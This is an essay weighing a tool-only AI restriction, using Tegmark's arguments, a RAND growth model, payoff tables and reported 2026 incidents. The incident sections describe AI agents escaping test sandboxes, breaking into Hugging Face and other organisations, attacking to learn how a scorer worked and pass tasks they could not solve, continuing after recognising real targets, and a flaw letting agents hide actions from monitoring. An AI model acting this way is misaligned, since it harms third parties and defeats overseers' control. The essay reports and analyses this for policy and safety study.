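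How quickly training gets cheaper depends mostly on how fast the methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous system costs $100 million today. If only the hardware gets cheaper, by 15% a year, training will still cost about $20 million after ten years. If better methods and cheaper hardware together cut the cost by 50% a year, it will be under $100,000. Cheap training would threaten any limit on dangerous AI, including a ban on superintelligence, so it gives campaigners little reason to drop one such limit in favour of another.

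### Tegmark's answer from self-interest

A reader named Nicholas wanted an answer to the rivalry between the United States and China that would satisfy both nationalists and people worried about safety. Tegmark replied that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party needs an agreement to begin, because each has its own reason to stop a domestic company from building an AGI that takes power away from it. Once both had prevented this at home, they would share an interest in preventing it everywhere else. He thinks this has not happened because leaders do not yet understand the payoffs, and he blames a well-funded disinformation campaign like the one for tobacco.

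Another reader, Akash, asked whether any circumstances would make Tegmark support a race, such as clear evidence that China was determined to build AGI as fast as possible. Tegmark repeated the argument from self-interest and named no such circumstances. He was more specific with a reader who thought permanent dictatorship was a more likely danger than extinction. Tegmark answered that even then it would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said both countries would do better to develop powerful AI that they could control, and he presumed that nuclear deterrence would still keep either from trying to conquer the other.

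This is a good argument against AI that its owner cannot control, since no government wants its own software to overthrow it, but it does little to support a tool-only restriction in the ordinary sense. An assistant that books flights or repairs code does not threaten any government, and the firms that use it may pay more tax. Both countries could therefore ban uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest and still compete to sell the best agents.

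Leaders' decisions also depend on whether they believe AGI can be controlled. A government that trusts its engineers to contain AGI will see self-interest as a reason to hurry. One reader pointed out that it might race even if it thought AGI far too dangerous to release, because it would want to study a copy in a sealed laboratory before its enemies had one. The more danger campaigners described, the more such a government would spend. Tegmark's plan depends on leaders understanding the risk, but the reader argued that they could understand it and race anyway, unless they also believed the AI would escape from the laboratory.

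*Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, defends a position close to Tegmark's. It argues that people who think racing serves a powerful country's interests underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to that country and neglect the alternatives. If that is right, a country that holds back loses less than the competitiveness objection suggests.

The dispute continued after Tegmark's institute published its statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Tegmark divided people in AI safety into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and those who want nobody to race. He wrote that people who favour racing usually call superintelligence inevitable and blame capitalism, weak regulation or China. He had invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the statement, and none did. One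 reader replied that most of the money and influence in effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much work on AI safety, also supported racing.

By then, some campaigners had already put their effort into a different demand. In 2024, Tegmark's readers were asking whether tools could compete, and a year later he was asking people to oppose superintelligence.

### RAND's two worlds

Tegmark claims in *The Hopium Wars* that AGI would, for now, add little to what tool AI can deliver, and that AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for. Bogdan thought this very unlikely if "tool AI" excluded language models and the agents built on them. Sytsma (2025) addressed the question quantitatively in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. RAND funded the work partly with donations, including some from Jaan Tallinn, who had questioned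 Karnofsky about tool AI in 2011. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

Sytsma compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. He describes them as extremes that mark out the range of possible outcomes and not as predictions. They start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology, and they differ in how they produce goods:

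Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, and *H* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents at work, and *ω* is how many human workers each agent is worth, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10.

If an economy with 100 human workers adds 100 agents, each worth one worker, its labour doubles. With the same capital and technology, its output rises by 57% (2 to the power of 0.65 is 1.57). Tool World would need another 100 human workers to do the same, and Sytsma assumes its population grows by 0.7% a year at first, slowing to 0.5% in 2045.

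Agents run on computing hardware, so their number rises with the amount installed. Sytsma assumes that the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware each year and that its price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. To represent AI that builds more AI, he also assumes that from some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices increase the number of agents per unit of hardware.

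Agents affect research in a similar way. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but slow population growth still limits the number of researchers. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, each equivalent to 1 to 20 humans, and the economy can add researchers by building more agents.

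Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time.

| Result | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The mean gap in growth is 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap is 2.6. Tool World finished ahead in about 2% of the runs, by roughly a tenth of a point a year, when agents were inefficient and short of hardware. It could probably do so because, in Sytsma's equation for research, human researchers in Agent World get no help from AI tools. This would explain the apparent conflict with Branwen's short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool.

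### The average run and the typical run

In different places, Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. The figure in his table of results is 3.55. A reader who starts from the growth rates would expect much less, because a steady gap of 3.8 points gives

(1.058 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

Both numbers can be right, because a few runs grow explosively. Compounding makes those runs count for far more in an average of final output than in an average of growth rates.

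Ten invented runs illustrate the effect. Tool World grows by 2% a year in all of them. Agent World grows 2.6 percentage points faster in nine and 14.6 points faster in the tenth, so the average gap is 3.8 points, as in Sytsma's results. After 20 years, Agent World is 1.65 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine runs and 14.5 times as large in the tenth. The average of the ten ratios is 2.9, although none of the runs has a ratio close to that.

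At the median gap, Agent World ends up about 65% larger than Tool World. That would still be an extraordinary gain from a single policy choice, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of "nearly four times" that people quote as the economic loss from keeping to tools. The headline figure is an average that depends on a minority of extreme runs.

Those runs depend on numbers that nobody has measured. When Sytsma tested which assumptions best predicted the gap, the strongest predictor was how many agents a unit of hardware can run. He lets this number vary a thousandfold and classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The share of output that the economy spends on hardware also mattered a great deal, and he classes the evidence for it as weak.

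### Assumptions that favour agents

Agent World grows faster largely because of how Sytsma defines the two worlds, as he says. He limits Tool World by the size of its population and removes that limit from Agent World. He also gives Tool World fairly weak tools, which speed up research but do nothing directly for a nurse, an accountant or a travel agent, and which don't improve within a run.

If tools instead made every worker 30% more productive by 2045, Tool World's output would be about 19% higher with the same capital (1.3 to the power of 0.65). Changing this one assumption would cut Agent World's typical lead by more than a third, from 65% to about 40%.

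Sytsma's assumptions about Agent World, by contrast, are generous: people have worked out how to keep agents safe and under control, displaced workers find other things to do, no political backlash slows adoption, and energy supplies never become a constraint. He also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, though he notes that studies of existing AI suggest it complements human labour, which is closer to Tool World. He concedes that these simplifications probably bias the results towards the benefits of agents.

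The two worlds also poorly match what campaigners want. Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tool AI, but a self-driving taxi replaces a driver, which AI never does in Tool World. Aguirre would permit narrow agents that people can control. Sytsma's estimates therefore apply to a much stricter restriction than either proposes.

We can also learn little from them about the agents people have now. In runs where AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth improved only slightly. Where it made up 90% or more, the gap in annual growth had passed 25 percentage points by 2045. Nearly all the extra growth therefore comes from agents taking over almost all research. People who pay for coding agents in 2026 want help with code, which is weak evidence that an economy where agents do almost all the research is possible.

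### How much risk the gain would justify

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost growth. This is the total present value of the output lost up to 2045, discounted at 8% a year. The higher figure is for a planner who hardly minds uncertainty, and the lower one is for a very cautious planner. The uncertainty is only about how much the economy will grow, since none of the runs includes a disaster.

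The sum is smaller than an economy 3.55 times as large might suggest, because the gap opens late, usually after 10 to 15 years, and at a discount rate of 8% a dollar earned in 2045 is worth 21 cents today. A planner who dislikes uncertainty also gives less weight to the few explosive runs.

The same figures show how much danger would cancel the gain. Let *V* be the value today of everything the country would ever produce in Tool World, *G* the extra value from Agent World, and *p* the added chance that agents cause the loss of everything. In purely economic terms, agents are worth the risk if

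(1 − p) × (V + G) > V

and the two sides are equal when p = G / (V + G). The table gives this break-even chance for three values of the future, measured in years of current output. Its last column uses Sytsma's highest estimate of the gain if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

| Value of all future output | Gain of 1.2 years' output | Gain of 2.8 years' output | Gain of 7.7 years' output |
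|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 6.6% | 14.1% | 31.2% |
| 30 years | 3.8% | 8.5% | 20.4% |
| 100 years | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7.1% |

If growth is 2% a year, the top row corresponds to Sytsma's discount rate of 8%, the middle row to about 5% and the bottom row to 3%. A lower discount rate would also raise the gain, so the middle and bottom rows somewhat understate the risk that would be worth taking.

Someone who thinks agents add a 1% chance of losing everything should accept the risk in all nine cells of the table, while someone who puts the chance at 10% should refuse it in six. The economic gain therefore cannot settle the dispute between campaigners and their critics, who disagree mainly about the size of the risk. The calculation also measures a catastrophe only by the output it would destroy, so anyone who cares about the people as well would accept less risk than the table allows. Sytsma calls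 the threshold relatively modest and finds this surprising, given how much his assumptions favour agents.

His conclusion about delay is less convincing. He estimates that if agents became able to multiply a year sooner, the gain would be worth 60% of annual output in the median run, or about 5% a month. A safety measure that delayed this by more than 24 months would then cost more than 1.2 years' output, the amount that would make a cautious planner accept Tool World. But his formula counts all growth after that point, including growth that Tool World would have had anyway. For an economy growing at a steady 2%, the formula gives about 20% of annual output. Subtracting that 20% lowers the cost of a year's delay to about 40% and raises the threshold from 24 months to 36.

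### Companies, countries and the same rule

A company that sells only tools while its rivals sell agents may well lose customers. This is a reason to want a law, which would bind the rivals too. If every travel agency in a country has to let customers approve their own bookings, none can undercut the others by skipping the approval. Foreign competition would remain, but how much it matters varies by trade. A hairdresser has no foreign competitors, but a software firm may lose export orders to firms in a country with no such rule.

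Safety rules for other products have survived this kind of pressure. Tegmark points out in *The Hopium Wars* that countries set standards for medicines and aircraft in their own interest, and that their regulators later aligned the rules, which made it easier for firms to export. The comparison works best for standards that make a product more attractive to buyers. An airline gains passengers if people believe its planes are safe, but a firm that has to approve every action of its software gains less unless its customers also value the approval.

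RAND's model contains only one economy, so it cannot show what would happen between countries. Sytsma says the model leaves open whether a country without agents would fall permanently behind or catch up by importing what agents elsewhere had invented. For example, a drug designed by an AI system in one country can cure patients in another.

If two equal economies grew apart steadily at the model's median rate, the one with agents would be 13% larger after five years, 29% larger after ten and 65% larger after twenty. In most of Sytsma's runs, the early gap was smaller than this. A country could therefore keep a restriction for several years, watch its rivals and repeal the rule before it had lost much output. Being able to repeal it later would help little if agents gave a rival a military advantage long before they made it richer, and the model does not include weapons.

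The argument about rival states weakens the case for a tool-only campaign more on safety than on growth. A country that gives up agents alone forgoes their full economic gain but still faces danger from other countries' agents. Suppose that agents around the world add a 10% chance of losing everything, and that the country values its future at 30 years' output. If the gain from agents is worth 1.2 years' output, a domestic restriction is worthwhile only if it removes at least 36% of the danger. If the gain is worth 2.8 years' output, the restriction has to remove at least 84%. A country that is home to most of the leading AI companies might achieve the 36% reduction by itself, but almost any other country would need its rivals to restrict agents too.

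A national restriction could be bearable and still achieve too little. That is an argument for demanding the same rule in several countries at once, which is harder to win. The recent success of agentic products means that a country gives up more by holding back, but it does not show what a government would do if a rival offered to hold back as well.

### Other demands

Anyone who advises campaigners to replace the tool-only demand with another should compare the two, for example by multiplying each demand's chance of success by the share of the danger it would remove. Suppose a tool-only restriction has a 2% chance of becoming law and would remove half the danger, while a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause has a 20% chance and would remove 4%. The restriction then removes 1% of the danger on average, and the liability law removes 0.8%. If the spread of agents has halved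 the restriction's chance, from 2% to 1%, it removes only 0.5% on average, and campaigners should switch to the liability law.

With other invented numbers, they should not. If the restriction started with a 5% chance, halving it would still leave an average of 1.25%, well above the figure for the liability law. The shift to agents affects this decision only by lowering the chance of success, and nobody can tell from sales figures how much it does so. The calculation also treats the demands only as competing uses of the same effort, but a campaign for a strict rule may make a liability law look moderate, or may make both look extreme.

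The arguments from existing users and from economic growth also count against different demands. People who already use agents have most to lose from a strict tool-only restriction. They would lose nothing from the AGI ban Aguirre wants, because nobody has AGI today. But in Sytsma's model the greatest gains come from AI that can replace human researchers almost entirely. Aguirre's ban would prevent those gains, while a ban on booking assistants would reduce growth very little. Investors and ambitious governments therefore have most reason to fight the AGI ban, which users would find easiest to accept.

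## Weighing the case that the shift strengthens a tool-only campaign

Competitive pressure makes a tool-only restriction hard to pass, but it can also be a reason for having one. If a company that holds back alone only loses customers, appeals to restraint will not work, whereas a law would bind its rivals too. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2012.

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that each company gains by switching to agents, whatever its rivals do. The second, which people often leave unstated, is that everyone ends up worse off once all companies have switched.

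### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose two AI firms each choose between selling tools and selling agents. A firm's payoff combines everything it cares about into a single number, including its share of the damage if agents go wrong. If both firms stay with tools, each gets 3. If only one switches to agents, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both switch, neither gains customers, both carry the risk, and each gets 2.

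The table gives one firm's payoff in each case. For someone who thinks agents are safe, only the payoff when both firms switch changes, rising from 2 to 5. The penalty columns subtract an expected penalty of 2 (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) whenever the firm sells agents.

| This firm sells | Its rival sells | Agents are risky | Risky, with penalty | Agents are safe | Safe, with penalty |
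|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents | Tools | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tools | Agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents | Agents | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

If agents are risky and no law forbids them, each firm does better by switching to agents, whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises from 3 to 4 if the rival sells tools, and from 1 to 2 if the rival sells agents. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. A firm that went back to tools alone would drop to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the penalty, switching yields 2 instead of 3 if the rival sells tools, and 0 instead of 1 if the rival sells agents, so both firms stay with tools. Any expected penalty above 1 would have this effect. Neither firm then pays a fine, and both are better off than they were without the law.

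Someone who thinks agents are safe would expect the same switch and welcome it. The firms end up with 5 each, and a restriction that held would leave each with 2 less. The restriction would also be harder to enforce. With an expected penalty of 2, a firm whose rival has already switched gets 3 by switching too and only 1 by obeying, so both may break the law if each expects the other to. The expected penalty would have to exceed 4 to rule that out.

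In both markets, an observer would see two firms move from tools to agents. Evidence that competition drove the shift therefore supports the first premise but does not settle the second.

The second premise depends on risk. Suppose agents are worth 5 to each firm unless there is a disaster, which would cost each of them 100. If the chance of disaster when both firms switch is *p*, each firm's expected payoff is

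5 − 100p

If the chance of disaster is 3%, each firm gets 2 when both sell agents, as in the risky market. If it is 1%, each gets 4, which is better than the 3 each gets from tools. The break-even point is 2%. Two people can therefore agree about competitive pressure and still disagree about the law, because one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 3%. Above 4%, a firm whose rival sells agents would do better to keep to tools, even without a law. The argument from competition applies best to dangers between 2% and 4%, which are large enough to leave both firms worse off but small enough for each firm to accept.

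These payoffs count only the firms. If agents mostly harm outsiders, the firms could earn 5 each while the public loses more than the firms gain. The public would then have good reason to want a restriction that the firms would oppose. This case for a restriction also depends on how much harm agents do.

### Restraint without a law

The firms in the table choose only once, whereas real companies revise their products every few months and watch their rivals. Suppose each firm sells tools for as long as the other does, and switches permanently if the other switches. A firm that breaks ranks gains 1 in the first quarter and loses 1 in every later quarter. If it values each quarter at a fraction *d* of the one before, holding back is at least as good when

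d / (1 − d) ≥ 1

This is true whenever *d* is at least one half. Most firms value next quarter's profits at far more than half of this quarter's, so competition does not make voluntary restraint impossible.

Restraint between competing firms is fragile. Each firm has to notice quickly when the other switches to agents, which is difficult if the other uses them only inside its own laboratory. The threat to follow also has to deter a firm from switching first, and it would not if the first firm to switch gained a permanent lead. Restraint is harder among twenty firms than between two, especially if some of them publish models that anyone can run and modify. Promises of restraint are therefore more useful when outsiders can check whether companies keep them.

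### What agents did in 2026

Since the disagreement is about risk, the incidents of 2026 matter more to it than another year of sales figures would.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped from the isolated computers that ran the tests and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging system. A research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training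 for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which it does not name.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged an average of nine or ten messages a minute, day and night, so a person could not have supervised them by reading the messages as they were sent.

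OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others declined. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they could not solve. The investigators had limited independence, because they spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. They state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also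 relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure led its main rival, Anthropic, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

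Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can. The six occurred in tests where the internet connection was live, though Anthropic and its testing partner believed it was closed. In a properly sealed test, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody, so the review would not have counted it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. In 10 of its 122 runs of a security challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI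 contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier.

Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two other incidents that happened while OpenAI's agents were gathering information from federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to access government data. In the other incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. Neither incident appears to have exposed non-public information. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number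 indicates how widely the agents strayed but doesn't measure the damage they did.

### How much the incidents change the risk

In all three July incidents, the testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off or reduced the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold. It also found that its current monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The independent investigators' remit did not include checking these findings.

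The tasks were unusual too. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so the trouble was concentrated where agents could not succeed and kept trying. Ordinary customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. A traveller may ask for a seat on a sold-out flight, and a very persistent assistant might try to get one in a way she would never approve of.

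Misconfiguration explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly treated real companies as part of a simulation. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. But one of its models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest model stopped when it realised this, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a real application. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

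OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and training may have made them more likely to try. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Developers use the same kind of training to make agents useful, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour elsewhere.

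The incidents should raise most people's estimate of how often agents will exceed their instructions. They are weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster, because the damage was limited and people eventually stopped it. In the example with two firms, someone who began with a 1% chance of disaster would have to double that estimate before a restriction broke even. Doubling it would be reasonable for someone who had assumed that agents could not coordinate or escape a test environment. Someone who already expected this might barely change their estimate, or even lower it if the new safeguards work.

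The incidents also provide little evidence that competition makes companies careless, because AISI, a government body with no AI products to sell, had similar problems. A survey of business executives by the consulting firm Ernst & Young, cited in an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, provides more direct evidence. It found that 47% admitted bypassing their own safeguards for "urgent deployment". This suggests that companies are less likely to keep their own commitments when they are in a hurry, although the urgency may not have come from competition.

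### Appeals to slow down

People inside the companies have begun to ask for outside help. By the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington days after the Hugging Face disclosure, over 1,100 scientists and senior AI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports that the signatories included senior staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support international efforts to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. They wanted the option of slowing down, and did not ask anyone to give up agents.

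Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to a report that month by the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman pledged to match it. One would expect the same order from the payoff table, because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but could lose its position by slowing down alone. Evaluators could also help rivals trust each other's promises, if the companies let them publish what they find.

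### Eleven days without tools

OpenAI also paused some of its own work. Immediately after the July attack, it stopped using its leading models in research wherever they could execute code. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs resumed first, while the largest stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra to customers six days later.

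The second pause is more relevant to a tool-only restriction. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted by the Press Trust of India that month. Inference means running a trained model. The wording implies that people at OpenAI could still ask these models questions but could not let them act.

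The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. In the meantime, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, tightened its network, improved its ability to shut agents down and barred internet access during training. OpenAI therefore treated the ban on action as a way to gain time to improve containment, and used agents for part of that work.

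Outsiders have not yet confirmed that the containment is good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified this.

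Anthropic stopped some work as well. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, mentions a temporary halt in training. In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic describes a narrower halt, in which it paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped external security tests.

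OpenAI's two training pauses count against the strongest version of the claim that no company can hold back alone. They add up to about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and 1 October, and the company reported great cost and delays to its research. However, the work it described resuming in October was training and internal use, so customers apparently kept their agents throughout. Eleven days is also too short for a rival to win many customers. The pauses show that a company will give up some research time after an alarming incident, which is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping an agent off the market while competitors sell theirs.

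OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and decided for itself when it had met that condition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, as its models approached the framework's thresholds. Some revision makes sense after an attack that the old rules failed to prevent. But a company that can change both the rule and the test for meeting it can also relax them when a competitor gets ahead.

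The White House accord of 29 September did little to change this. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so in the two-firm example its legal penalty is zero. The auditors could still make restraint easier if they told each company what the others were doing. Days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China. Advocates of a law therefore have to persuade a government that, like the companies, sees itself as a competitor.

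### Who draws which lesson

Tegmark has used the Hugging Face attack to argue for regulating the AI industry, which he considers "less regulated than sandwiches". In his interview with Democracy Now!, he described passive chatbots as "so yesterday" and warned that AI systems now have their own goals and pursue them in the world. He acknowledged that the attack caused no enormous harm but called it a "canary in the coal mine".

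The evidence supports his point about action better than his point about goals. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. At OpenAI, the attack grew out of an attempt to pass an assigned test. Some agents did make a worrying change of purpose, leaving their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group, but Wijk and colleagues still connect most of the activity to beating the scorer.

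In the interview, Tegmark warned mainly about superintelligence and supported building "some brakes". The incidents fit his wider position well, because he defines tool AI by control and OpenAI had plainly lost control of these agents. The incidents strengthen his demand for proof of control, but an agent could still meet that demand.

The Common Dreams article comes closer to calling for tools in the ordinary sense. It refers to the swarms of misbehaving agents and argues that AI could have developed as specialised tools for working with people, such as one that helps radiologists read X-rays. It asks whether a town should hand its water treatment plant to an agent that performs perfectly 99 times out of 100. The water plant example supports a tool-only rule for critical services much better than it supports one for travel assistants.

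Hugging Face was the main victim, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argues that no company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. OpenAI also argues that capable models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

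There is less evidence about what the public thinks. In the poll that accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% of likely American voters wanted humans in charge. But the poll appeared four months before the July attack, so it cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

The Ernst & Young survey covers executives, who choose whether to buy agents. Of those whose organisations use them, 85% said at least some agents had acted without real-time human involvement, and 26% admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents in their organisations. Among all the executives, 36% reported an AI incident that had caused loss, disruption or damage to their brand. Buyers with such experiences may support stricter rules, but the figures also show that many organisations would have to change their practices to comply.

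The shift may win campaigners allies for reasons unrelated to security. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Unions have more reason to oppose an agent that replaces an employee than a tool that helps her, so each new agentic product makes the distinction matter more to them. Their support would help a campaign even if agents turned out to be safe, so it is little evidence that a restriction is wise.

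### What would have prevented the incidents

A campaigner who cites these incidents needs to show that a tool-only restriction would have prevented them. The table compares that restriction with two less restrictive measures. The entries are judgements about what would probably have happened under each.

| Incident | Isolation that worked | A person approving each outside action | Tool-only rule for products on sale | Tool-only rule that also covers development |
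|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's test runs | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| AISI's test runs | Yes, but AISI had allowed internet access | Probably | No | Only if it applied to government testers |
| Federal websites | No, the agents had to search them | Probably, for the SEC posting | Only if the agents were part of a product | Yes |

A rule about products would not have covered any of the three July incidents, because they happened in tests. Campaigners who rely on these incidents therefore need a rule that extends to laboratory tests, which is a much larger demand. Such a rule would also forbid the experiments that reveal what agents can do, unless the law exempted them. AISI's runs show that exempted experiments would carry some of the same danger.

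Requiring staff to approve each action might have failed in Anthropic's case because they shared Claude's mistaken belief that the test had no connection to the internet. A reviewer who thought the test was a simulation could easily have approved an attack on a company. In the Hugging Face case, a reviewer would probably have refused to let agents use strangers' credentials, but the test would have been much slower with hundreds of agents waiting for answers.

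The companies chose isolation, which would have been the cheapest remedy. But isolation has to work every time, and OpenAI's agents found new ways out in September. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because someone has to notice a dangerous action and stop the agent before it does serious damage. The best argument for a tool-only restriction over these milder measures is that a model that cannot act does not have to be caught in time. This argument gets stronger as agents get faster and better at finding security flaws, and weaker if containment improves faster than they do.

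The incidents also support laws that would still let companies sell agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers be able to run the models involved, see complete records and interview staff. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, suggests the law should force companies to accept such inquiries after sufficiently serious incidents. Proposals in Congress include an AI Kill Switch Act, which appears on a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Competition is another reason to make these measures compulsory, since if only one company accepts inspection, it may be delayed while its rivals are not.

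Finally, the same incidents give companies and governments a reason to want more agents. OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to be able to carry out similar attacks soon, and it wants defences that work as fast as the attacking agents. If criminals or hostile states use agents, a security team that must approve every response could lose control of its systems before it approves the first one. A tool-only restriction would protect people from the agents it prevented, but it could slow their response to any that remained.

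## Drafting a restriction that could hold against the pressure

A law that banned companies from selling agents would not stop their customers from making them, because a customer who buys a capable model as a tool can turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

### The loop a customer can add

The missing part is the agent loop, in which a scaffold carries out each action the model specifies and returns the result. *How to build an Anthropic agent loop*, a guide from the software vendor PromptLayer, recommends a set-up in which the customer's own program runs this loop. That program can refuse an action or stop the loop, and only the model has to come from the seller.

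A travel agency could therefore buy the assistant that only lists flights and write a program that asks it what to type into the next box on the airline's site. The program types the answer, pastes the resulting page into the next question, and repeats this until it has paid for the flight. The agency would then have a booking agent, even though the seller supplied only advice.

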